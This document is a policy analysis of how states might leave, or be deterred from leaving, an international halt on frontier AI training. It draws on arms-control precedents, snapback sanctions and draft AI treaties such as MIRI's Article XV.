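Public opinion would therefore restrain the United States more than China. An American president who left openly would have to explain himself to Congress, the press and the laboratories, while a Chinese leader could shape much of the discussion in advance. If either government cheated in secret, public opinion could not restrain it until someone exposed the cheating, and an American secret is more likely to leak. This imbalance might make American negotiators reluctant to rely on public opinion. It might also slightly reassure the Chinese side, because Beijing could follow the debate in Washington and get some warning before an American exit.

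## What the other parties do when one state leaves

If neither its reputation nor its voters keep Orvia in the halt, its gain from leaving depends on how Tamrin responds. Tamrin can leave too, stay in the halt alone, bargain for Orvia's return, or use pressure or force to stop Orvia from training. In Gan's baseline, where complying is worth 2.5 to each state, Orvia gets 3.2 if Tamrin stays in the halt alone and 1.0 if Tamrin restarts in time. Gan models neither bargaining nor coercion. Leaving would benefit Orvia if Tamrin offered it better terms to return, and coercion would make leaving a bad choice only if it was likely to work.

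### Leaving too

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and allowed Japan three tons for every five that Britain or the United States had. Finke notes that after a minimum term of about fourteen years, any party could end the treaty with two years' notice and without giving a reason. One party's notice ended it for all five. Japan wanted equality with the two larger navies and gave notice in December 1934, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain began building two new battleships on the first day of 1937, and in November Japan began the *Yamato*, which was to be larger than any of its rivals.

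Under this rule Japan could not leave while its rivals stayed bound, which removes the most advantageous kind of exit. The rule deters only a state that prefers the treaty to a race. Japan's leaders evidently preferred a race to a permanent ratio of three to five, and a state held in second place by a halt might come to prefer one too.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States also disliked being bound while China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended the treaty in reply, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States tested a missile in the banned range about two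 weeks later. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in 2025. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, cites the INF Treaty as an example of a treaty of unlimited duration that ended because a withdrawal made it ineffective.

If the American accusation was right, Russia cheated for at least five years before the United States withdrew in response. The military balance in Europe could withstand that. In an AI halt, the other parties would have a year or less to respond, and withdrawing after that would be useless.

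### Staying without the leaver

The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other state has left. The remaining members continued whatever emissions cuts they had been making, and the United States still benefited from them, which is about the best outcome a departing state can hope for. But staying in the agreement doesn't require much. According to Finke, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

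A state can even gain by leaving a treaty if its allies stay in it. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights. Its European allies could still photograph Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia asked the allies to guarantee that they would not share their pictures with the United States, was dissatisfied with the answer, and left in December 2021. The treaty still binds some thirty states, most of which have little reason to watch each other. A halt with many members would have the same problem if Orvia left and its allies stayed, because they could keep inspecting Tamrin's data centres and tell Orvia what they saw. The halt treaty should ban members from passing inspection data to a state that has left.

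Five members of the Mine Ban Treaty left within a few months of each other. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced their decision to withdraw on 18 March 2025, and Finland followed about two weeks later, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. The dates and reasons below come from five 2025 United Nations documents, *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

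| State | Notice | Date of effect | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war has destabilised European security, and Estonia needs the "broadest possible flexibility of action" |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The region's security has changed fundamentally, and no other weapon can replace what mines add to its defences |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine although Ukraine is a member, and mines would slow an invasion |
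| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Finland must prepare for long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Hostile states may exploit the "military asymmetry" that Poland's restraint creates |

Nobody imposed a serious penalty on the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty. Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by the 22MSP President*, expressed deep regret on behalf of the treaty's presidency and noted that no member had ever withdrawn before. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts the five withdrawals as the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, asked the departing states to keep observing the treaty's norms.

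None of the five notices of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty cites another member's departure, although together they look like a chain reaction. They all respond to the same threat, from a neighbour that never joined. Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Lithuania at the UNGA80 First Committee* (2025) records that Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. More than 150 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, most of them with no such neighbour. In a halt, a country outside the treaty that approached the AI frontier could similarly lead several members to withdraw at once, even if none of them had cheated.

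### Bargaining for a return

The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, complaining about the agency's budget. President Bush announced in 2002 that the country would return because UNESCO had reformed, and it rejoined in 2003. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) describes this case and also lists twelve organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, six of which it later rejoined. The quickest return, to the International Labour Organization, came five years after the United States announced that it would leave.

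Five years is far too long for a halt, so Tamrin would have to strike a bargain during Orvia's notice period, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. It would also have to avoid rewarding Orvia for leaving. If Orvia gets a larger share of something for coming back, it can give notice again next year, and so can Tamrin. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research on this effect in the European Union, where refusing to accommodate a leaver should discourage others from following. Support for integration rose in other member states after Britain's difficult exit. Tamrin could reduce the problem by offering changes that apply to both sides and that Orvia could also have obtained by staying, such as inspection rules that protect the layout of every data centre.

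### Which treaties survive

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found that, on average, a member's exit did not make an organisation more likely to die in the following year, even when several members left at once. The risk was about five times higher when a founding member left, with an uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 20 times, but in some cases the founder probably left because the organisation was already failing.

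Organisations that lost an economically powerful member survived more often than others, and only five of those 51 later died. After the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, the agency lost a quarter of its budget and cut its staff, and these reforms kept Britain and Germany as members. The statistical result is weaker than it looks, because the estimated effect is so extreme that probably no organisation in the sample died within a year of losing a powerful member. That leaves slower declines unexplained.

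These findings offer little reassurance about a halt between two states, because the data included only organisations with at least three members. The researchers also removed two small organisations that had dissolved after recent withdrawals, because a member leaving a body that small is nearly the same as the body dissolving. One of the two was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that is more like an AI halt than most of the organisations they kept.

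The size of a treaty matters less than what its members get from each other's restraint.

| Treaty | Members before the exit | Is a member's restraint useful without the leaver's? | Was the leaver a main reason for the treaty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Hardly, since only relative strength counts | Yes | Ended for all |
| INF Treaty | 2 main parties | Hardly | Yes | Ended |
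| Open Skies | 34 | Partly, since the others can still observe each other | Yes, both leavers were | Continues without its main purpose |
| Paris Agreement | About 195 | Yes, every cut reduces warming a little | One of several | Continues |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Over 160 | Yes, it spares a member's own civilians | No | Continues |

A halt between the United States and China would have two members, and each would be the other's main reason for signing. It would resemble the INF Treaty in both respects.

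The value of restraint by one state alone is less clear for AI than for missiles, because a state's own models may escape its control. Gan simulated a twelve-month pause in his scenario. If both states kept it, the risk of catastrophe was 27%, against 80% in a full-speed race. If only the leader paused, the risk was 29%, because the follower would spend that year catching up, mostly with models too weak to do the greatest harm. The result depends on Gan's assumption that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other's programme. The leader also can't stay paused for more than a year without being overtaken.

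In Orvia's treaty, however, the leader is the one leaving. Tamrin's restraint would remove much less of the danger, because Orvia would be training the most capable models. So a halt might last for a while after the follower left, if the leader's government feared its own AI more than its rival's, but it would probably end if the leader left.

### Restarting in reply

Tamrin's obvious threat is to start training again if Orvia does. The threat deters Orvia only if Tamrin would rather race than wait, and Gan's formulas showed that a danger finding can reverse that preference. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race that both governments judged too dangerous when they signed, and Tamrin's own people would bear that risk as much as Orvia's.

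In Gan's game, a state that starts advancing can't stop, so the others can only respond to a breakout with an unlimited race. Real governments could choose a more limited response. After Japan left the naval talks, Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in 1936 with an "escalator" clause, which let them exceed its limits if a country outside it did. They used the clause in 1938, when Japan would not say how large its new battleships were, and raised their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

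A halt could likewise let the injured state train only up to the level the leaver had reached. Tamrin would lose less by carrying out that threat, so it could more easily make the threat credible. But the threat would also be weaker, because Orvia would keep its head start. Tamrin would also have to work out what level Orvia had reached without inspectors there, since Orvia would have sent them home. The naval powers guessed wrong about Japan's *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

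### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different threat, sabotage. They argue that a state racing for dominance in AI endangers its rivals because it will either lose control of its system or gain the power to dictate to everyone else. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable such a project by covert interference, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack, and this prospect should deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree on steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

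Sabotage has one advantage for a halt. It restores the pause if it works, so Tamrin can sincerely prefer it even when the danger finding has made a race look worse than surrender. But it punishes Orvia less than a race would. Suppose, in an extension of Gan's numbers that is not his, that sabotage stops Orvia's programme and leaves both states paused after Orvia has paid the full cost of development. Orvia then gets a payoff of 1.9, compared with 1.0 in a race. Sabotage would have to succeed at least 54% of the time to make leaving a bad bet, while a threat to restart needs only a 32% chance of timely detection. If the attack also destroyed hardware worth 0.9 to Orvia, a 32% chance of success would be enough, but Orvia would be much more likely to retaliate.

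Critics mostly doubt that governments could run such a system. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it requires red lines that rivals can observe and understand, the ability to sabotage, and the will to do it. AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let a rival state see in and interfere, which no government would choose for its own laboratories. A halt treaty would help by defining the red line, but it would not make governments more willing to carry out the sabotage. An American president would still have to order an attack on a nuclear power's infrastructure because of a training run.

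*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that AI may make it harder to establish who carried out an attack, and that nobody knows how a state would respond to a strike on its AI infrastructure. The response would probably depend on how much its armed forces relied on the data centre that was hit, so striking a halted data centre that still serves the military would be very dangerous.

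*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, prefers deterrence to racing because the threat of sabotage slows both sides down. But if better monitoring and security made covert sabotage infeasible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The halt might hasten this, since the security audits that Scholefield and colleagues want would also make laboratories harder to sabotage.

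Deterrence requires credible restraint towards an adversary that cooperates as well as a credible threat against one that doesn't, a point that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes from Schelling. If Orvia believed that Tamrin might attack its data centres on suspicion alone, it would have more reason to leave the halt, because staying would not protect them. Inspections would reassure both sides, which suggests that sabotage can supplement verification but not replace it. MIRI researchers' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accordingly requires credible evidence of dangerous AI work before "Protective Actions" can be taken against a state that has left.

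The nearest real case is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, which damaged them but also led Iran to shut inspectors out, so nobody outside the country can now say where its enriched uranium is. If Tamrin attacked Orvia's data centres, it might likewise stop one training run but be unable to monitor the next. Economic penalties carry less risk of war, but they take longer to work than a training run takes to finish, and governments often fail to agree on them once a state has left.

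## Penalties that follow automatically from leaving

Governments find it hard to agree on a penalty after a state has left a treaty, because by then each has an ally or trading partner to protect. They could agree on the penalty earlier, before anyone knows who will leave. A state thinking of leaving could then look up the penalty, and nobody would have to assemble a coalition during the crisis. Most proposals of this kind date from after North Korea's exit from the NPT, which brought no sanctions until the country tested a bomb.

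### A standing resolution for states caught cheating

Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (2007), he argues that a threat deters a government only if the government expects to be caught early and knows that the consequences are then "unavoidable (and not simply possible)". He proposed that the Security Council adopt two binding resolutions that name no state.

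One proposed measure would take effect whenever the IAEA reported a state in breach of its safeguards agreement. The state would have to stop enriching uranium and extracting plutonium for a fixed period, but could keep its power stations running. Suppliers could send it nuclear material only with a guarantee that inspections would continue after its membership ended. Inspectors could also ask the UN Security Council for wider powers, such as prompt interviews and access to original documents.

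The other resolution would apply if that state then left the treaty. The Council would have declared in advance that such a withdrawal is a threat to international peace, a finding the UN Charter requires before the Council can impose sanctions. The IAEA would supervise the immediate removal of the nuclear material and equipment the state had obtained as a member. A state with a clean record could leave without facing these measures.

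Goldschmidt thinks governments would also report a breach sooner if they knew the consequence in advance. In November 2003 the IAEA's head reported that Iran had breached its obligations. Britain, France and Germany agreed to delay sending the case to the Security Council in exchange for a voluntary pause in enrichment, and many governments feared that a referral would mean sanctions. He argues that the three would have had no reason to wait if everyone had known that a referral meant only a compulsory pause. That is plausible, but Iran could still have ignored an order to pause, as it ignored later ones.

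Goldschmidt writes that the Council would "automatically" give inspectors the extra powers, but in an appendix he reassures the five permanent members that this would need a separate resolution, which any of them could veto. Neither resolution contains economic sanctions. He calls the removal of equipment a normal consequence of the state's own behaviour, but doesn't explain who would remove it from a country that refused.

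Goldschmidt (2010) went further in the case of Iran. He wanted the Security Council to define strong sanctions that would start without another vote if Iran produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. He acknowledged that this had no precedent. Iran has since enriched uranium to 60%, so the sanctions would have started years ago if the Council had adopted his text.

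Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, had mixed feelings about such schemes. In New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, he describes a much harsher one by a writer named Ramberg, whose timetable of penalties reached military action in week nine. Ford first questioned, as a lawyer, whether the Council could use its binding powers against a state not yet identified, but he did not find this doubt decisive. The Council had done something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups.

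### What a departing state could keep

France's *Strengthening the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2004) proposed that a state leaving the NPT should stop using all nuclear material, facilities and technology it had acquired abroad, and should return, freeze or dismantle them under inspection. Suppliers would write the same ban into their agreements and extend it to sensitive items that the buyer later made with their help.

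A year later the European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) adopted these points and added some that answered North Korea directly:

- The three months' notice would start when the state sent a written note to every party, and no other declaration could shorten it.
- The Security Council would examine the stated reasons urgently and consider a special inspection.
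- A state that prepared its withdrawal in order to build weapons would be violating the treaty's objectives while still a member.
- Everything the state had developed for peaceful purposes would stay under inspection after it left.

The European rule covers more than the French one because it includes equipment a state built for itself. North Korea had built its own plutonium plant, so the French rule would have covered little of the equipment that mattered. The European rule would have covered the plant, although North Korea had already sent the inspectors home. Return clauses put the most pressure on a country that wants foreign power reactors and expects to keep needing foreign fuel.

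Both papers also restated that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. This is already the law, but restating it would make it harder for governments to treat a withdrawal as ending that responsibility. Germany, which had proposed that a state in breach should not be able to leave at all, resubmitted its paper in May 2005. Canada complained that the treaty gave its members no way to meet quickly when one of them left, according to the Acronym Institute.

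The European rule on preparation would suit a halt, since Orvia could spend its notice period buying chips and getting ready to train again. A halt treaty could forbid a departing state from preparing a frontier training run before its notice expired. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the ban, though, because Orvia could say it had bought the chips to serve customers.

### Why the review conferences adopted none of it

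The NPT's members review the treaty every five years and decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. Some have objected that penalties for leaving would rewrite Article X, which requires only notice and reasons. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal contained in article X* (2014) replies that rules on how states use the right to withdraw do not amend the treaty, and that the remaining members' interests are "no less supreme" than those of the member that leaves.

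This reply is convincing for some of the proposals. A supplier may sell a reactor on any lawful terms, including a duty to return it, and Article X does not affect that. But the group also says that material acquired under the treaty must stay under inspection after withdrawal. A state's standard safeguards agreement ends when the state leaves the treaty, so for many states this would be a new duty.

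Many non-nuclear states also resent a treaty that lets five countries keep their weapons. Goldschmidt expected them to see any amendment as more discrimination, so he preferred Security Council resolutions aimed only at states in breach. That would not have satisfied everyone, since those five countries have vetoes on the Council.

Resolution 1887 came closest to success. Heads of state and government adopted it unanimously at a Council meeting on 24 September 2009, according to France (2010). Its language on withdrawal only encourages and urges suppliers, which probably made unanimity possible. In 2014 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative was still inviting suppliers to adopt standard return clauses, which suggests many had not.

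Withdrawal came up again in 2026, when the United Nations listed measures to address it among the issues for that year's review conference. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a paper filed by eleven states, had already dealt partly with discouraging withdrawal, and an Iranian lawmaker had introduced a withdrawal bill weeks before the conference opened. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, put forward four versions of an outcome document. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the third revision cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. His account of what remained includes no measure on withdrawal.

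The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main reason was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Members who could not agree on that sentence were very unlikely to agree on penalties for a state in Iran's position.

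### Snapback

One automatic penalty that has been used is *snapback*, the return of earlier UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to prevent it. The Council created it in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and lifted its sanctions on the country.

Normally a permanent member can veto new sanctions, but Resolution 2231 let a permanent member use its veto to bring sanctions back. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to carry it out. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not block their return with a veto, because that required passing the resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

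The United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly because they thought the United States had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany gave notice of snapback on 28 August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions by six months also failed, and they returned on 27 September.

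The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). Snapback brought them back within a month of the notice. It did not need a majority in the Council, but it did need a government willing to start it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, after the American exit, yet the three European governments that started snapback waited until seven weeks before their right to do so expired.

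Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending all the sanctions. China's ambassador repeats this position in Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026). Britain says that the sanctions bind every UN member. No court has settled the question, and each government acts on its own reading.

The dispute has also stopped the UN from checking whether states comply. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council has not agreed on a chair for its Iran sanctions committee, so the committee can't work. Russia and China rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for the monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that had eleven votes in favour. Under Resolution 2231, a veto could not block the return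 of the sanctions, but it can still block the later decisions needed to enforce them. France's ambassador said his country would study how to ensure enforcement. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the panel on North Korea.

There is no good measurement of the sanctions' effects. Tehran Times' *China, Russia dismiss Iran UN sanctions as void* reports that Iran's currency fell sharply in the weeks before the sanctions returned and that the panic subsided afterwards. The newspaper wanted to show that the sanctions had failed, and traders may have reacted early. The effect of the UN measures would be very hard to isolate, because the United States had already imposed heavy sanctions of its own and a war began five months later. Snapback has not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites.

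### Penalties that don't need the Security Council

In theory, the Security Council could adopt a snapback for an AI halt. If Orvia were a permanent member, it could not veto the return of penalties under a resolution it had already accepted. But it would have to accept the resolution first, and it could ignore the penalties afterwards. Russia and China ignored the restored sanctions on a third country, so neither they nor the United States would be likely to enforce such measures against themselves. The penalties would have to come from the other states' own laws.

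American law already contains such penalties. Under a 1994 statute, the president must cut off aid, arms sales and some bank lending to a non-nuclear state that tests a nuclear device. India tested in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. Pakistan tested about two weeks later, even though it had just seen the law applied. In July, Congress exempted food exports so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan, and by the autumn it had given the president power to waive most of the sanctions. President George W. Bush lifted nearly all the remaining sanctions in September 2001.

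The penalty took effect automatically, but it did not last and deterred neither government. Both countries were fairly poor, and the United States could punish them at little cost to itself. Orvia and Tamrin would be much larger trading partners, and each country's exporters would press for exemptions from the first week.

A snapback could work in domestic law too. Tamrin's parliament could pass an export ban that begins when Orvia stops observing the halt and stays in force until parliament votes to end it, with no power for the president to waive it. But the president would then have less to offer in the talks that might bring Orvia back. The law could partly solve this by ending the ban as soon as inspectors confirmed that Orvia had again stopped training.

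Three kinds of penalty seem large enough to matter, and each has a different weakness.

**Chips.** Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A cut-off would slow China if it left, but the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Threatening to stop those sales would deter China only if Washington resumed them during the dormant period, and China could then stockpile. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off the United States, but both depend on its military protection. A cut-off also leaves a state with the chips it already has, which may be enough for the training run that others want to stop.

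China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In 2025 it restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States and won relief from some American measures. Restricting these exports is probably the strongest economic threat against an American exit, although doing so repeatedly gives American firms a reason to find other suppliers.

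Tariffs are easy to write into law, but they also hurt the country that imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. Both cut them steeply within about five weeks. Neither government seemed able to bear tariffs on that scale for long, even in a dispute both had chosen.

Smaller exporters could follow the nuclear example. New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT* describes Goldschmidt's later advice that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, should sell only to states with inspections that can't lapse. Chip suppliers could write a ban on frontier training after a state leaves the halt into each sales contract, and refuse repairs and software updates to any buyer that broke the ban. This would need no Council vote, but the suppliers would have to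 agree among themselves.

### How large a penalty, and who would still sign

Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how large the penalty must be. At baseline, a state gains 0.7 from an unanswered breakout, which is more than a quarter of its total payoff from complying. If it left openly and was certain to face the penalty, a penalty of 0.7 would cancel that gain. If it expected only an even chance that other governments would keep the penalty in place, the penalty would have to be 1.4.

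Penalties would be most useful after a moderately frightening test result, when Tamrin can no longer credibly threaten to restart. If a lone advance carries a 28% risk, Orvia's gain from leaving is only 0.3, and a modest but certain penalty would offset it. The penalty can still deter Orvia because an export ban would harm Tamrin much less than a race that might kill its own people. If Orvia cheats in secret and inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be about three times as large, or roughly 0.9.

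None of these penalties would deter a government that expects a decisive lead. It would assume it could end the export ban on its own terms, much as it would stop caring about its reputation.

Automatic penalties could also keep states from signing. If the penalty is 0.7, a government that sees a 10% chance of ever wanting to leave expects to lose 0.07 by accepting it, while one that sees a 50% chance expects to lose 0.35. The penalty therefore mainly discourages governments that expect to leave from signing, which is useful unless one of them is the United States or China. It also discourages honest governments that fear a false accusation, and a dispute like the one over Orvia's scores of twelve and nine would give them good reason for that fear.

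A penalty that applies only to members gives states a reason never to join. Goldschmidt's resolutions would have punished a state that joined the NPT, cheated and left, but not India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined. An export ban would avoid this if it covered any state that trained above the compute threshold during a halt, whether or not it had signed.

Members could also avoid a penalty for giving notice of withdrawal by never giving it. Iran keeps inspectors out of its bombed sites while remaining in the NPT, and a penalty for leaving would give it one more reason to continue. In a halt, the penalty should therefore be triggered by training, or by shutting out inspectors for more than a few weeks, rather than by a formal notice. Someone then has to determine that this has happened, and they may hesitate if they know their finding will trigger the penalty.

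Goldschmidt answered the same worry about the IAEA by noting that its board decides by simple majority, with no vetoes, and that in 2004 it reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", which did Libya no harm. But Libya had confessed and was cooperating, so the board lost nothing by being lenient. Orvia's institute would be reporting on its own government, and Tamrin's would be accusing a rival on partial evidence. A small first penalty, such as a suspension of new chip deliveries that grew each month until inspectors returned, would make such a finding easier to issue and a mistaken one easier to undo.

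## What draft AI treaties say about leaving

Draft AI treaties contain few exit terms that negotiators of a halt could copy. The most detailed are in Article XV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

The MIRI treaty is not conditional. From the day it took effect, members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they would need approval for runs above 10²². They would also have to move every group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored buildings, where the chips could still run existing AI models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many organisations that have never trained a frontier model. An Executive Council, initially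 made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

### Article XV, clause by clause

The treaty has no end date, and the researchers think the halt may have to last for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as several years in which safety researchers solve the problems they set out to solve, but Article XV includes none of these. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and members outside the Council get no vote. India or Britain could therefore face tighter limits that it had never accepted, and could avoid them only by withdrawing.

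Under the draft treaty, any member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in arms control treaties. The researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent but leave out its requirement that the departing state explain which events it means. If Orvia gave notice on these terms, it would not have to give a reason that Tamrin could check or dispute.

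The notice period is twelve months, the same as in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The researchers chose a long period because the departing state must do a lot before it goes. It must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also send its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking machines abroad, to recipients the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. The researchers found no real precedent for this. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, could probably not leave without giving up a large part of its most important export industry.

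Leaving also doesn't protect a state from the draft's Protective Actions, which any member may take against any state, member or not, that is trying or about to try to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that acts must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It doesn't need the Council's permission, so neither the United States nor China could veto an action in advance, but the Council reviews each one afterwards.

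The researchers give two reasons for making exit so hard. They think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no state should be able to escape the ban by resigning. They also fear that if one state left the treaty to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They concede that barriers to exit are hard to build in practice, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They hope that a state that has given up its chips will not need to be attacked.

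### Why a state would give up its chips first

A state that says its supreme interests are at risk will usually want more freedom to act, but if it withdraws under Article XV, it has less than it had as a member. Members may keep their chips, run existing models and buy new hardware from each other. A state that withdraws lawfully loses its chips, can't buy replacements from members, and may still be attacked. If Orvia wants to leave so it can train its next model, lawful withdrawal is useless, and it would do better to cheat, or to give notice and then refuse to hand anything over.

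Some states, such as those with few AI chips, might accept the terms and leave because they resented foreign inspectors or objected to an amendment. For the United States or China, though, the terms come close to banning withdrawal. The researchers more or less say this, writing that departing states would "forgo the right to AI infrastructure".

The clause still has some value if Orvia refuses. Orvia would be in breach while still a member and would remain responsible for that breach after leaving. Tamrin would also learn from the refusal why Orvia was leaving. Other governments would probably agree more easily on sanctions against a state that had openly kept its chips than against one they merely suspected. But Article XV sets no timetable for removing the chips, so Orvia could promise to cooperate and refuse only in the twelfth month. If Orvia had to remove a quarter of them every three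 months, Tamrin would know about a refusal by the end of the third month.

Supervision is another weak point, because the Executive Council has to approve where the chips go and the departing state may be one of its two members. *Article XV*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by giving the job to a single international agency, although either state could still turn the agency's staff away.

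Tamrin would also have no lawful way to resume training in response, because withdrawing would require it to give twelve months' notice and surrender its own chips. MIRI's draft forbids the response that deters a breakout in Gan's model. The researchers presumably intend this, since a race would bring superintelligence sooner, but it leaves the treaty dependent on sanctions, sabotage and force. Their precedents for using force are Iran and Iraq. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Unlike the states most able to wreck an AI halt, neither country had nuclear weapons.

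The draft also asks members not to retaliate against a Protective Action that follows the rules. A state that has left is no longer bound by this, so going by the text alone, an attack on a former member is more likely to start a war than the same attack on a current one. The researchers base the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, a justification many international lawyers would reject when the threat isn't imminent.

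### Finke's shorter commitment

Finke instead assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in training, while a few states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. Because he relies mainly on reputation to hold the great powers to the agreement, he looks for terms they would be willing to sign and keep.

He recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely speed up again, and the members would have to accept its conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

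Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a rival outside the agreement could build. In his scenario, an outsider that was far behind has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre is twelve months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke uses the shorter figure so that members can withdraw before the outsider is ready. Most treaties have a longer notice period.

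This reasoning protects the state that leaves, whereas MIRI's twelve months protect the states that stay. Finke's figure may also be lower than his scenario requires, because an outsider that finished its data centre in month four would still have to train its model, which could take months more. He also assumes that members can't predict or prevent the outsider's build-up, although large data centres under construction are visible in satellite images. He accepts that monitoring compute could remove this problem and that faster construction would make it worse.

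Finke would include no right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave for its first fourteen years or so, and to the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval example is less reassuring than he suggests, because by his own account several parties broke that treaty in spirit or outright, and Japan gave notice as soon as the treaty allowed.

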